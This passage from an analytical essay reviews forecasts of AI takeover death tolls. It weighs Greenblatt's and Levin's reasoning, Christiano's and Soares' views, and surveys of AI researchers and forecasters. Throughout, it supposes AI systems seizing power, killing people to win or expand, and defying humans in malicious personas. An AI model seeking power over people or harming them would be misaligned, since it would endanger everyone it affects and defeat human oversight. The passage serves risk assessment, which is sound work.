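| AI systems that actively want people dead | 4% | Small |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Greenblatt has in mind AI systems that kill people to improve their chances of winning or of staying in power, and failed attempts by other AI systems along the way. The average shares overlap, because someone who dies in the takeover can't also die in the expansion. He rounds the total chance of extinction to 25% and supposes that about 35% of people die in the remaining cases, which gives

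0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The figures for industrial expansion depend heavily on whether an AI would care about people at all, since sparing them would take so little of its resources. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to spare them and a roughly 80% chance that this would be enough, which makes the chance that it spares them nearly 70%. After adjusting for AI systems that care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly, he ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. One commenter would put the chance of a slight motive no higher than 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 12.5% and leave out Greenblatt's adjustments, the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity rises to about 90%.

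In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano said that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of causing billions of deaths. This is close to Greenblatt's figure, but it measures something else. If "billions" means anything from two billion people to all eight billion, a 50% chance implies that a takeover would kill between an eighth and a half of humanity on average, before counting takeovers that kill fewer people.

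Another participant, apparently Greenblatt, first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. When someone questioned this, he said he was now closer to a third. He later edited his comment to say perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. He made these changes after thinking further about the same arguments.

Soares gave no probability in that discussion, but he thought every plausible future after such a takeover involved what he would call death. He thought an AI was unlikely to let humanity survive, confined to the solar system with simple technology.

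### How capability affects the death toll

More capable AI systems would be more likely to take over, but a takeover by them might kill fewer people, since weaker systems have more reason to kill. A very powerful system could disarm people without killing many of them. But it could also expand its industry much faster, so people's survival would depend more on whether it cared about them.

Levin, a critic of Greenblatt's estimate, expects AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, because he doubts that people would die passively as a side effect of industrial growth. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would fight, and either they would win before the AI had a decisive advantage or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, he argues, the AI would have to care just enough to spare the survivors but too little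 to avoid the deaths.

He adds that defences often hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares the range of possible outcomes to that of plane crashes. Roughly half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about a third or a half, because few combinations of speed and angle produce that result. Within a few decades, nuclear weapons went from destroying one city to being numerous enough to destroy tens of thousands, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence's power would stop at the level needed to kill half of humanity.

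Levin's last reason is that AI systems may not be rational. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A much stronger system in that state might try to kill everyone even if it lost a great deal as a result.

The argument about resistance is a good objection to Greenblatt's picture of deaths as a by-product, because people would probably notice an industrial expansion that was ruining the planet. The comparison with plane crashes is weaker, because passengers all experience the same impact, whereas people live on every continent, and the RAND researchers found isolated communities very hard to reach. History also includes cases between the two extremes, such as the colonisation of North America, which only a minority of the Indigenous population survived.

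Levin's numbers need care as well. He gives a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He then says that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. But if half of humanity dies in the middle case, his three outcomes imply an average of only

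0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50% + 0.63 × 0% = 33%

The three percentages and the 89% therefore can't all be conditional on a takeover. They are consistent if the 63% covers futures without a takeover. The other two outcomes then add up to 37%, and 33 divided by 37 is 89%.

On this reading, Levin's estimate leaves out takeovers that spare nearly everyone, and only one of his two peaks describes a takeover. If such takeovers accounted for 13 of the 63 percentage points, the total chance of a takeover would rise from 37% to 50%, and the average death toll in takeovers would fall from 89% to 66%. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore partly about how often an AI could take power without killing many people, and the 89% figure seems to be based on this never happening.

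### Surveys that don't assume a takeover

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each person received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general, and 10% for the question about people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

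It is odd that the narrower question had the higher median, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. The difference may be partly chance, since many people answer in round numbers, so a few answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least about 10%, compared with 51% on the narrower one. A third version, also about AI advances, had a median of 5%.

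In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel of AI experts it regularly surveys about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than 10% of all people to die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything on this scale could happen.

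The same experts thought less severe harm was far more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, most often through infrastructure failures or cyberattacks. They gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity by the same year, even if progress was rapid. Neither question was limited to power-seeking AI, so both figures also include accidents and attacks by people using AI.

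In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants gave separate estimates for extinction and for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people. Grace and colleagues cite the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, the medians were 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but both groups seem to have thought that about a fifth or a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction.

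People who work on existential risk gave higher estimates. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
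| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

### What the questions leave out

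When a question combines extinction with disempowerment, the answers don't show which one people expect. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. The median included both answers, although the two attendees disagreed about what they were predicting.

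Questions about deaths have the opposite problem, because they can leave out a takeover that kills no one. If AI systems took over peacefully and left everyone in comfort, this wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the definition given to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In another of the institute's projects, 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI risk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. The project defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. That definition also excludes permanent AI rule over a prosperous humanity.

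It helps to ask about likelihood and severity separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on both over three rounds. But even a well-defined question can get very different answers if its format changes. In 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for the chance as "1 in" some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People may find it harder to write 0.00001% than to write a very large number after "1 in".

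Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey of AI researchers framed its extinction question. The response rate was low, at about 15%, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisation ran the survey again in 2024, but it had not published the results by October 2025.

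### Few respondents and no track record

Thousands of people have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but very few have published figures for how many people would die in a takeover. Greenblatt describes his estimate as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Christiano and Soares said they hadn't thought about the question much, because they would be just as concerned about takeover whatever the answer. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to worry, but it gives people in this debate little reason to work out the number carefully.

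The estimates are not independent. Greenblatt and Christiano use many of the same arguments, so their agreement on roughly 50% is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Carlsmith noted that he discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct.

Forecasters normally earn trust by making many predictions and checking how they turn out. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of 200 events and ten of them happen, that is good evidence of skill. Takeover forecasts can't be tested this way, because a takeover could happen only once and the forecasts cover decades. If 2070 arrives without an existential catastrophe, a forecaster who gave one a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to what happened, and a forecaster who gave one a 5% chance will have assigned 95%. That would favour the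 more optimistic forecaster by a factor of only 1.04.
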